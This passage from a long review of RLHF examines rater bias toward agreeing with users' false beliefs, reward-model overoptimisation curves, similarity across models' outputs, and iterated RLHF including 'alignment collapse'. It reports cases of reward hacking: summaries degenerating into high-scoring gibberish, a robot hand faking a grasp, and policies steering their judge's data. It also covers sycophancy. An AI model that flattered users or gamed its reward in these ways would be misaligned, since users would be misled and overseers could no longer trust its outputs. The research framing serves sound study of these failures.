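To trace the tilt in the reward back to people, Shapira and colleagues define a measure of rater bias. It compares pairs of answers to a prompt that contains a false belief, with one agreeing and one correcting answer drawn from the base policy. If q is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the bias is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), averaged over all such pairs. If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time in every pair, the bias is about 0.5. When the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the bias equals agreement's lead in mean reward once the reward model has learned from unlimited data. A 62 to 38 split is therefore enough to produce the middle column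 of the table.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still earn less reward than corrections, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so poor that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the bias is about −0.1, so gentle training reduces agreement. If the raters' choices don't fit the formula at all, the bias and the learned reward can even have opposite signs.

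The bias is a preference for whatever stance the prompt contains, regardless of which side of a debate the raters are on. Raters might favour agreement with a user who thinks lightning never strikes twice, and equally with one who thinks it always does. A company that balances its data across opinions can still end up with a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement itself. This makes convergence more plausible, since raters with very different beliefs could produce the same habit. Some may find agreement kinder or more supportive. Others may share the user's misconception, which is why Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when raters wrote the prompt themselves.

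### A test with 64 answers on each side

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from factual benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to an earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

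On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than those that didn't. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user offered a guess. The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher reward, and ran best-of-n on a separate model's answers. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it had the higher reward and fell on the others. They also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it.

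The best-of-n result is limited evidence because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It shows that a bias toward agreement measured on scripted answers carries over to unscripted ones, but not that raters caused the bias. A small reward model may be unable to recognise the correct answer, which would be a model gap. The agreeing answers may also have been longer or more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no real misconception. For example, one asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

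The theorem predicts decline on these prompts, but it also predicts improvement on the other 60 to 70%. Suppose 35% of prompts follow the middle column of the table and 65% follow the right-hand column. Average agreement then falls from 20% to 19% at η = 1, returns to about 20% at η = 2, and rises to 25% at η = 4. An evaluator who watched only the average would see almost no change up to η = 2, even though agreement had doubled on a third of the prompts and more than halved on the rest. With unlimited optimisation, the average would approach 35%, the share of prompts on which the reward favours agreement. Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture when they optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, with some forms of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing.

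### What raters over-reward

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict the human choice. Its predictions were right for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as good as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same collection. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. The results therefore show a modest preference for agreement among one company's crowd-workers.

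*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, looked for the same preference in three collections with very different raters. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who made the choices | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
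|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The signs in the last column differ, which we wouldn't expect if raters everywhere shared one error. Visitors to a public website strongly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while the annotators in five countries slightly disfavoured it. Higher stakes raised the margin from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The three collections contain different claims and answers as well as different people, so we can't attribute all of this to the raters. Still, a universal taste for flattery would not easily explain these results. What a company's raters reward seems to depend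 a good deal on whom it asks and what it asks them to do.

Length is a simpler case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model. Preferring longer answers is partly reasonable, because they often contain more.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowd-workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. This is worse than a preference for confidence, because a rater who tries to reward accuracy will still reward tone by mistake.

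In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena published an analysis that separated the effect of an answer's style on votes from the effect of the model that wrote it. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features, while lists, headings and bold text had smaller ones. Adjusting for style changed some models' places in the ranking. A well-placed list can make an answer easier to use, though, and we can't tell from votes alone when it does.

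Raters may also over-reward familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological findings that people like text that is easy to process and tend to find it more truthful. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that human raters had judged equally correct, and measured how probable two large base models found each answer. The more probable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. In their model,

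reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base policy),

and they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a margin of 0.07. Probable text is also more likely to be grammatical and coherent, however, and raters are right to value that, so not all of α is error.

With this reward, the exact RLHF solution raises the base policy's probabilities to the power 1 + αη before any adjustment for true usefulness. (Zhang and colleagues write the penalty weight as β, so their exponent is 1 + α/β.) Among equally good answers, the common ones therefore become more common. If a base policy tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, then with α = 0.57 the trained policy tells the first 83% of the time at η = 5 and 94% at η = 10. These figures probably overstate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from likelihoods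 per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, a per-token version of the bias would raise 60% to only about 63% at η = 10.

Better reward models would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, which makes it a judgement gap. The bias also makes systems converge in an unusual way, because each policy moves towards the answers most typical of its own base policy. Different systems end up alike only if the same answers were already typical of their base policies.

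### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the resemblance in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and reported 25 of the models in detail. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they used these lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by competing companies in China and the United States, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, they produced some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

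The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues gave only answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and those score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original answers with a stricter comparison. It used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that the original work treated as a sign of convergence. In one of the original experiments, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded that level. Much, but not all, of the apparent resemblance therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register. The count of eight models per cluster is also ambiguous,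 because the expected number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

In the original work's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and Jiang and colleagues saw just two groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the original answers they obtained, alongside many rarer images. They confirmed the concentration on rivers, which appeared in 90% of those answers and in 80% of a fresh set from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither group has human answers to the same request. Without those, nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people or have simply learned what people usually write.

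Some of the sameness is also only a default, because training made less typical answers rarer without removing them. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Schaeffer and colleagues increased measured variety just by rewording the request, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

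Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models are part of the reason. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the average rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores such answers differently, it pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring one even though people don't prefer it. Part of the weaker correlation is a statistical effect, though, because correlations shrink in any group of answers whose ratings are nearly the same.

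### Other reasons for the resemblance

Competing assistants learn from much of the same public text, which makes their output similar apart from any effect of approval training. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare a model at successive stages of its training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of this kind by Liu, in which training on written examples preserved variety and later training on human preferences reduced it. After the preference training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning. Most of those questions have a correct answer, however, so some of the lost variety may have been errors. Not every kind of further training reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models trained on written examples can be either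 too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Models also learn from each other's output, either because developers deliberately train on it or because it has spread across the web. This would explain similarities in arbitrary details better than approval training does. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer a heroine called Elara, yet *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes Elara as a signature of Google's Gemma models and Elias as a favourite of others. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared data pipelines as possible causes of the phrases models share, but leave the question open. Approval training does give a specific reason to expect models to share a tendency to agree with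 users, though copying could also spread that tendency once one assistant had it.

Competing companies may even share raters. Scale AI and Surge AI have each supplied human feedback to several leading developers, and two developers that use the same workers and similar instructions could pick up the same faults from them, even if people in general don't share those faults. The disagreement between the three collections of human choices fits this explanation rather well. If it is correct, the convergence argument holds only in a weaker form, as a claim about current rating practices, which companies could change by recruiting different raters and asking them different questions.

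Automated raters can also encourage inappropriate agreement. In another experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a language model turned values such as supportiveness and empathy into marking schemes, and the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to score well on them. After 1,000 steps, training on schemes that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than training on schemes that played it down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Even so, companies that use similar automated judges and similar lists of virtues could reproduce one another's mistakes even if they shared no human raters.

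The most direct challenge to blaming RLHF for sycophancy is that models may be sycophantic before RLHF begins. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) showed Anthropic's models a short introduction in which a user revealed, for example, their political views, then asked a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's views. They did so about as often before RLHF as after many steps of it, which suggests that the tendency came from the text they had learned to predict.

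The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the test on OpenAI's models for a 2023 post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. The base models showed little or no tendency to side with the user, and the larger ones were no worse. Two models that OpenAI had tuned using human ratings, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did side with the user.

Both results may be correct, since the two companies trained their base models on different text. The test is also odd for a base model, which only continues a document. After a user's self-introduction, it might pick the matching answer because it is predicting what that user would say. Many of the questions were also about politics or philosophy, where a model can match the user's opinion without endorsing a falsehood.

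Under the covariance theorem, training can amplify sycophancy only if the base policy already shows some, because p(1 − p) is zero when the base policy never agrees with a false belief. It would count against approval training as the cause if agreement did not rise between the base policy and the trained one on prompts where the reward favours it. Perez and colleagues saw no clear rise, but they did not sort their prompts by reward, so increases and decreases could have cancelled out, as they nearly do at η = 2 in the example above. The comparison is even harder with newer base models, because they were trained on web text that includes many chatbot conversations and may have learned from it habits that approval training gave to earlier assistants.

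## How does quality change as one approval signal is pursued harder?

When developers train against a single, fixed reward model, the answers usually improve before they get worse. OpenAI's InstructGPT shows the improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written and then applied RLHF (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

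Those figures only measure approval, but more independent measures also improved. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to what the prompt contains, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often, although one of the smallest versions did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. These improvements can't all be credited to RLHF, because GPT-3 also lacked InstructGPT's imitation training. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a model trained only by imitation, but those comparisons again measure approval.

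Ouyang and colleagues report that scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage reduced all these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. A heavier KL penalty worked less well, since it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. The losses therefore look more like the result of forgetting than of pursuing a flawed score. They also show that quality can fall on unrated tasks while it rises on the tasks people rate.

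InstructGPT also learned to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused the problem by instructing labellers to reward humility.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI deliberately optimised models too far against a reward model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and labellers compared each summary with the one the post's author had written. The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

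Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training policies with different weights on the KL penalty. With one reward model, weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 let policies move 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the base policy, and the most extreme policy reached 250 nats. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. As optimisation continued, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became negatively correlated, so summaries with a higher predicted reward tended to be worse.

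The most heavily optimised summaries are barely English. A post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics became "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of abuse and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow almost the same template. This is a model gap, because the reward model gives high scores to text that people reject as soon as they see it. It is also an extreme case, since the policies that Stiennon and colleagues used for their main results were much closer to the base policy, at 14 and 18 nats.

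The larger reward model's choices also differed from people's on ordinary summaries, though less sharply. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people chose the improved version 76% of the time, but the model did so only 63% of the time. Even so, the learned reward was a better target than ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised ROUGE, also using best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

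### A formula for the rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues could have people judge only a limited number of policies. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, which let them measure the whole curve. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and recorded the gold score throughout.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

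best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are positive and depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises and β sets how strongly it is pulled back down. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base policy.

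The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a peak score of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak score of β × exp(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (both values are invented), the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Reaching this peak takes n answers, where log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25. For large n the fraction is almost exactly 1, so log n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

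| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve is very flat near the top. Sixteen answers give 79% of the possible gain and 100 give 94%, so a developer who pays for every answer has little reason to go near the peak. The decline is just as gradual, with the gold score returning to zero at twice the peak's d, or about 200 billion answers in this example.

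Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Its peak is also far more sensitive to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (again invented), the peak is at about 20 nats, and lowering β by an eighth, to 0.35, moves it to about 41 nats. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality peaks.

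Gao and colleagues also tested their best-of-n formula on new data, which matters because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models produced higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as size increased. In the formula, a lower β makes the peak later and higher. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart and interpret its decline as a sign that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better.

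Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a more capable policy does not exploit a reward model faster.

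The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty only limited how far they moved from the starting policy, much as ending the training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues re-examined the effect of data in 2026 with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models, from the Qwen3 family, have 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model. This peak grew slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). If the two were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only about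 40%. The simpler log M fitted almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

Their theory explains both the slow growth and the shape of the early rise. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the maximum gain, which is why scores rise in line with d when optimisation is light. The data impose a similar limit, because M comparisons contain information about only a limited number of answers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data. By that rule, ten times as many comparisons justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. They report how high the peaks were but not how quickly the scores fell afterwards.

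In one version of the experiment, random noise in the labels reversed about a third of the gold model's choices, but the peak still grew at roughly the same slow rate. Aouad and colleagues mention that combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human choices. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which relies on the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Solving that equation for the reward gives

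r(x, y) = (1/η) × log(π(y) / π_base(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy directly to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Because DPO has no separate score to exploit, one could reasonably hope that overoptimisation disappears.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarisation data. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven weights for the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat those written by people. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter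 models did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

The decline in quality varied a good deal. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters. But in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and quality held up better with larger reward models in the earlier experiments.

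Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The win rates clearly rise and then fall, but we can't determine from them which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to probability shifting toward answers that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely under the base policy, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO then requires only that the policy give those two answers equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each meets this requirement, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and gives 99% to the third answer, which no labeller has seen. In a small artificial environment, all three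 methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

Another experiment tested whether the models were simply exploiting a preference for length. Correcting for length changed the results at different levels of KL divergence, but it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Newer models and other kinds of reward

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes overoptimisation as "remarkably consistent across different alignment methods and model sizes". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, with some exceptions.

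One of the clearest recent examples of quality rising and then falling used lists of marking criteria instead of a reward model trained on human choices. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to score well on such lists and tracked a separate gold score on questions unlike those in the training data. In the medical test, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training score had reached 72%, while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Human approval plays no direct part in this kind of training, so the result suggests that the rise and fall comes from optimising any imperfect score.

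*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models that give their verdict in writing, either immediately or after reasoning about the answers. The experiments used an online form of DPO, and the gold score was an Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head results. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, increasing the size of the immediate judge from 4 billion to 8 billion and then 14 billion raised the peak gold score from 1,488 to 1,549 and then 1,719, in line with Gao and colleagues' findings. But among judges that reasoned first, the 14-billion version led to a lower peak (1,451) than the 8-billion one (1,507). Larger policies also peaked earlier when trained against reasoning judges, whereas Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size.

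KL divergence does not reliably predict when quality will start to decline. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with a version that drops the penalty for moving away from the base policy and rewards varied answers instead. Well-tuned ordinary RLHF stayed stable. Without the penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters suffered severe overoptimisation, but models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without an immediate collapse. A developer therefore can't apply one model's safe KL limit to another.

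As the theory would suggest, pursuing a flawed score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified four possible patterns when a system selects among finished answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery.

### Stopping in time

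A developer who knows where quality peaks can stop training there. In the medical test above, that would have meant ending the run at step 240 and keeping the gains. Gao and colleagues' formulas may let developers predict the peak from the early part of a run, although they would need a trustworthy score for that part. In direct methods, the usual training statistics can't replace such a score. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the win rate and how accurately the model predicted labellers' choices.

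Developers can ask people to compare answers from successive versions of the policy and stop training when the newer ones no longer win. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers would have rejected the gymnastics summary at once. Such comparisons make the worst model gaps fairly easy to avoid in a single run, provided someone pays for the comparisons and looks for rare failures as well as typical ones.

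The same check can't detect a judgement gap, because the raters' approval keeps rising and the developer sees no peak at which to stop. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model can't detect this gap either, and call this the main limitation of their work. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

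Rafailov and colleagues' results are harder to classify because their training data came from human labellers but GPT-4 judged the summaries. The experiment can't distinguish whether a falling win rate means that the policy had drifted away from what the labellers wanted or that GPT-4's standards for a good summary differed from theirs.

Simulated experiments may also underestimate the model gap. All of Gao and colleagues' reward models, including the gold one, are based on GPT-3, and they warn that similarities between reward models could make their results a poor guide to training with real people. If the gold model and the smaller ones overrate the same answers, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama gold model and smaller Qwen3 models, but both families were trained on large amounts of human text and could still share some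 mistakes.

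## Does retraining on fresh judgements correct the problem or compound it?

A developer whose policy has started to exploit its reward model can stop the run or start another round with new judgements, a method called iterated RLHF. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers, having been trained on few of them. Wolf and colleagues describe the method as widespread in industry. New judgements correct a model gap fairly well if the developer keeps the old judgements and doesn't build each round on an already damaged policy. They do not correct a judgement gap, and some ways of retraining let the policy exploit that gap further in every round.

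### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic test of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices, then optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured the results on 2,000 instructions not used in training. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one setting with four.

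In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The gap between the trained score and the gold score narrowed with every round, but each round helped less than the one before, and most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every method. When the researchers compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, not just the averages, they found that the scores diverged again in every round if the policy moved far enough.

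Part of this improvement could come from having more judgements rather than fresher ones. A developer who pools everything has 1,000 judgements in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 judgements also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresher judgements helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Pooling all the judgements worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats from the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues' main summarisation policies stayed much closer to the base policy, although their summaries were also much shorter than these answers.

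Pooling makes each round's reward model take more compute to train, so Wolf and colleagues looked for ways to carry information forward with less compute. They tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' parameters. With the small reward models, none of these matched pooling the data. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to it by the fourth round.

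The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had become so uniform that reinforcement learning had little variety to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the newly trained policy gave steady improvement on average, but it could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable method, but it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

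Four rounds of improvement do not guarantee that further rounds would fully correct the problem. The process would settle if it reached a reward model that retraining left unchanged. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so η was 10,000. Under the exact RLHF solution, increasing one answer's reward lead over another by 0.001 would multiply its odds relative to the other by about 22,000. Actual training stops well short of the exact solution, but two nearly identical reward models can still produce quite different policies.

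### When the policy generates its judge's training data

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In iterated RLHF, every answer earns a reward now and, once someone has labelled it, also changes the next reward model. Standard training accounts only for the immediate reward. They argue that ignoring the effect on the next reward model can lead to alignment collapse, in which the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's errors and retraining fails to remove them.

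A policy that took both effects into account would maximise

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

The first term is the ordinary reward for answer y to prompt x, and the second is the steering term. I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if this answer had slightly more weight in the training data. ḡ describes how the policy's average reward responds to a small change in each parameter. Multiplying these two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives how much producing this answer more often would raise or lower the policy's average reward after retraining.

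One might expect a policy with this kind of foresight to corrupt its judge. It can instead become more honest if the labels are accurate, because an overrated answer will lose its high score as soon as someone labels it. This is easiest to see in the simplified version that Gauthier and colleagues use in their experiments, which counts only an answer's effect on its own future score:

correction = −(r − U) × s.

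U is the answer's true utility, and s, which is never negative, measures how easily training can change the answer's score. Suppose, in an invented example, that a fabricated answer has a reward of 5 and a true utility of 2, while a sound answer has 4 for both. Standard training favours the fabrication because its reward is higher. If s is 0.5 and the correction counts in full, the fabrication's score drops to 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, below the sound answer's 4.

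The full steering term is less reassuring. It credits any rise in the average future reward, deserved or not, and Gauthier and colleagues note that answers which cause the reward model to overrate them receive a bonus. The theory also assumes that the reward model always has a single best setting of its parameters. This assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked in one of their own simulations, although the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact one.

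### How accurate labels can fail to correct an error

A toy experiment shows how the loop can go wrong even with perfect labels. An "answer" is a list of 50 numbers, of which only the first three matter. True utility reaches its maximum of 10 when those three are all 2 and the other 47 are zero. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights start near 1 for the first three numbers and near 0 for the others, all with small random errors. This score keeps rising in a straight line, so it cannot represent a utility that peaks and then falls.

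Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy relied more and more on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true utility dropped. With the correction, it ended up close to the best possible answer. Gauthier and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the policy finds the reward model's highest-scoring answer exactly in each round. They prove that this answer always points in the same direction as the reward model's weights. Its label can change the size of the weights but not their direction, so the initial error in direction remains after any number of rounds.

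For typical starting weights in this experiment, no answer in that direction has a utility above about 6, and the idealised process settles at about 4. The reward model's score for the policy's answer is then almost exactly right. The labels reveal no error because the policy never produces the better answers, so nobody labels them.

In a second simulation, the answers were lists of 10 numbers, and the reward model was a small neural network that learned from the 50 most recent answers. Standard training first approached the best answer and then drifted away. Enlarging the network from 32 to 256 units per layer largely eliminated this drift. Having the network learn from the 500 most recent answers did not reliably help, but having it learn from every past answer brought standard training near the best answer.

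Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter language model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a single prompt. Standard training selected the answer with the highest reward, while corrected training added the correction to the reward before selecting. The policy then learned to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. The "true preferences" came from a frozen 1-billion-parameter model, which gave higher ratings to answers with more probable wording.

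Because real developers have no access to U, the researchers tried two forms of the correction. One used the frozen model's preferences directly. The other estimated the reward model's errors from how its scores had changed at its last update, assuming that an answer had been overrated if its score fell. This estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

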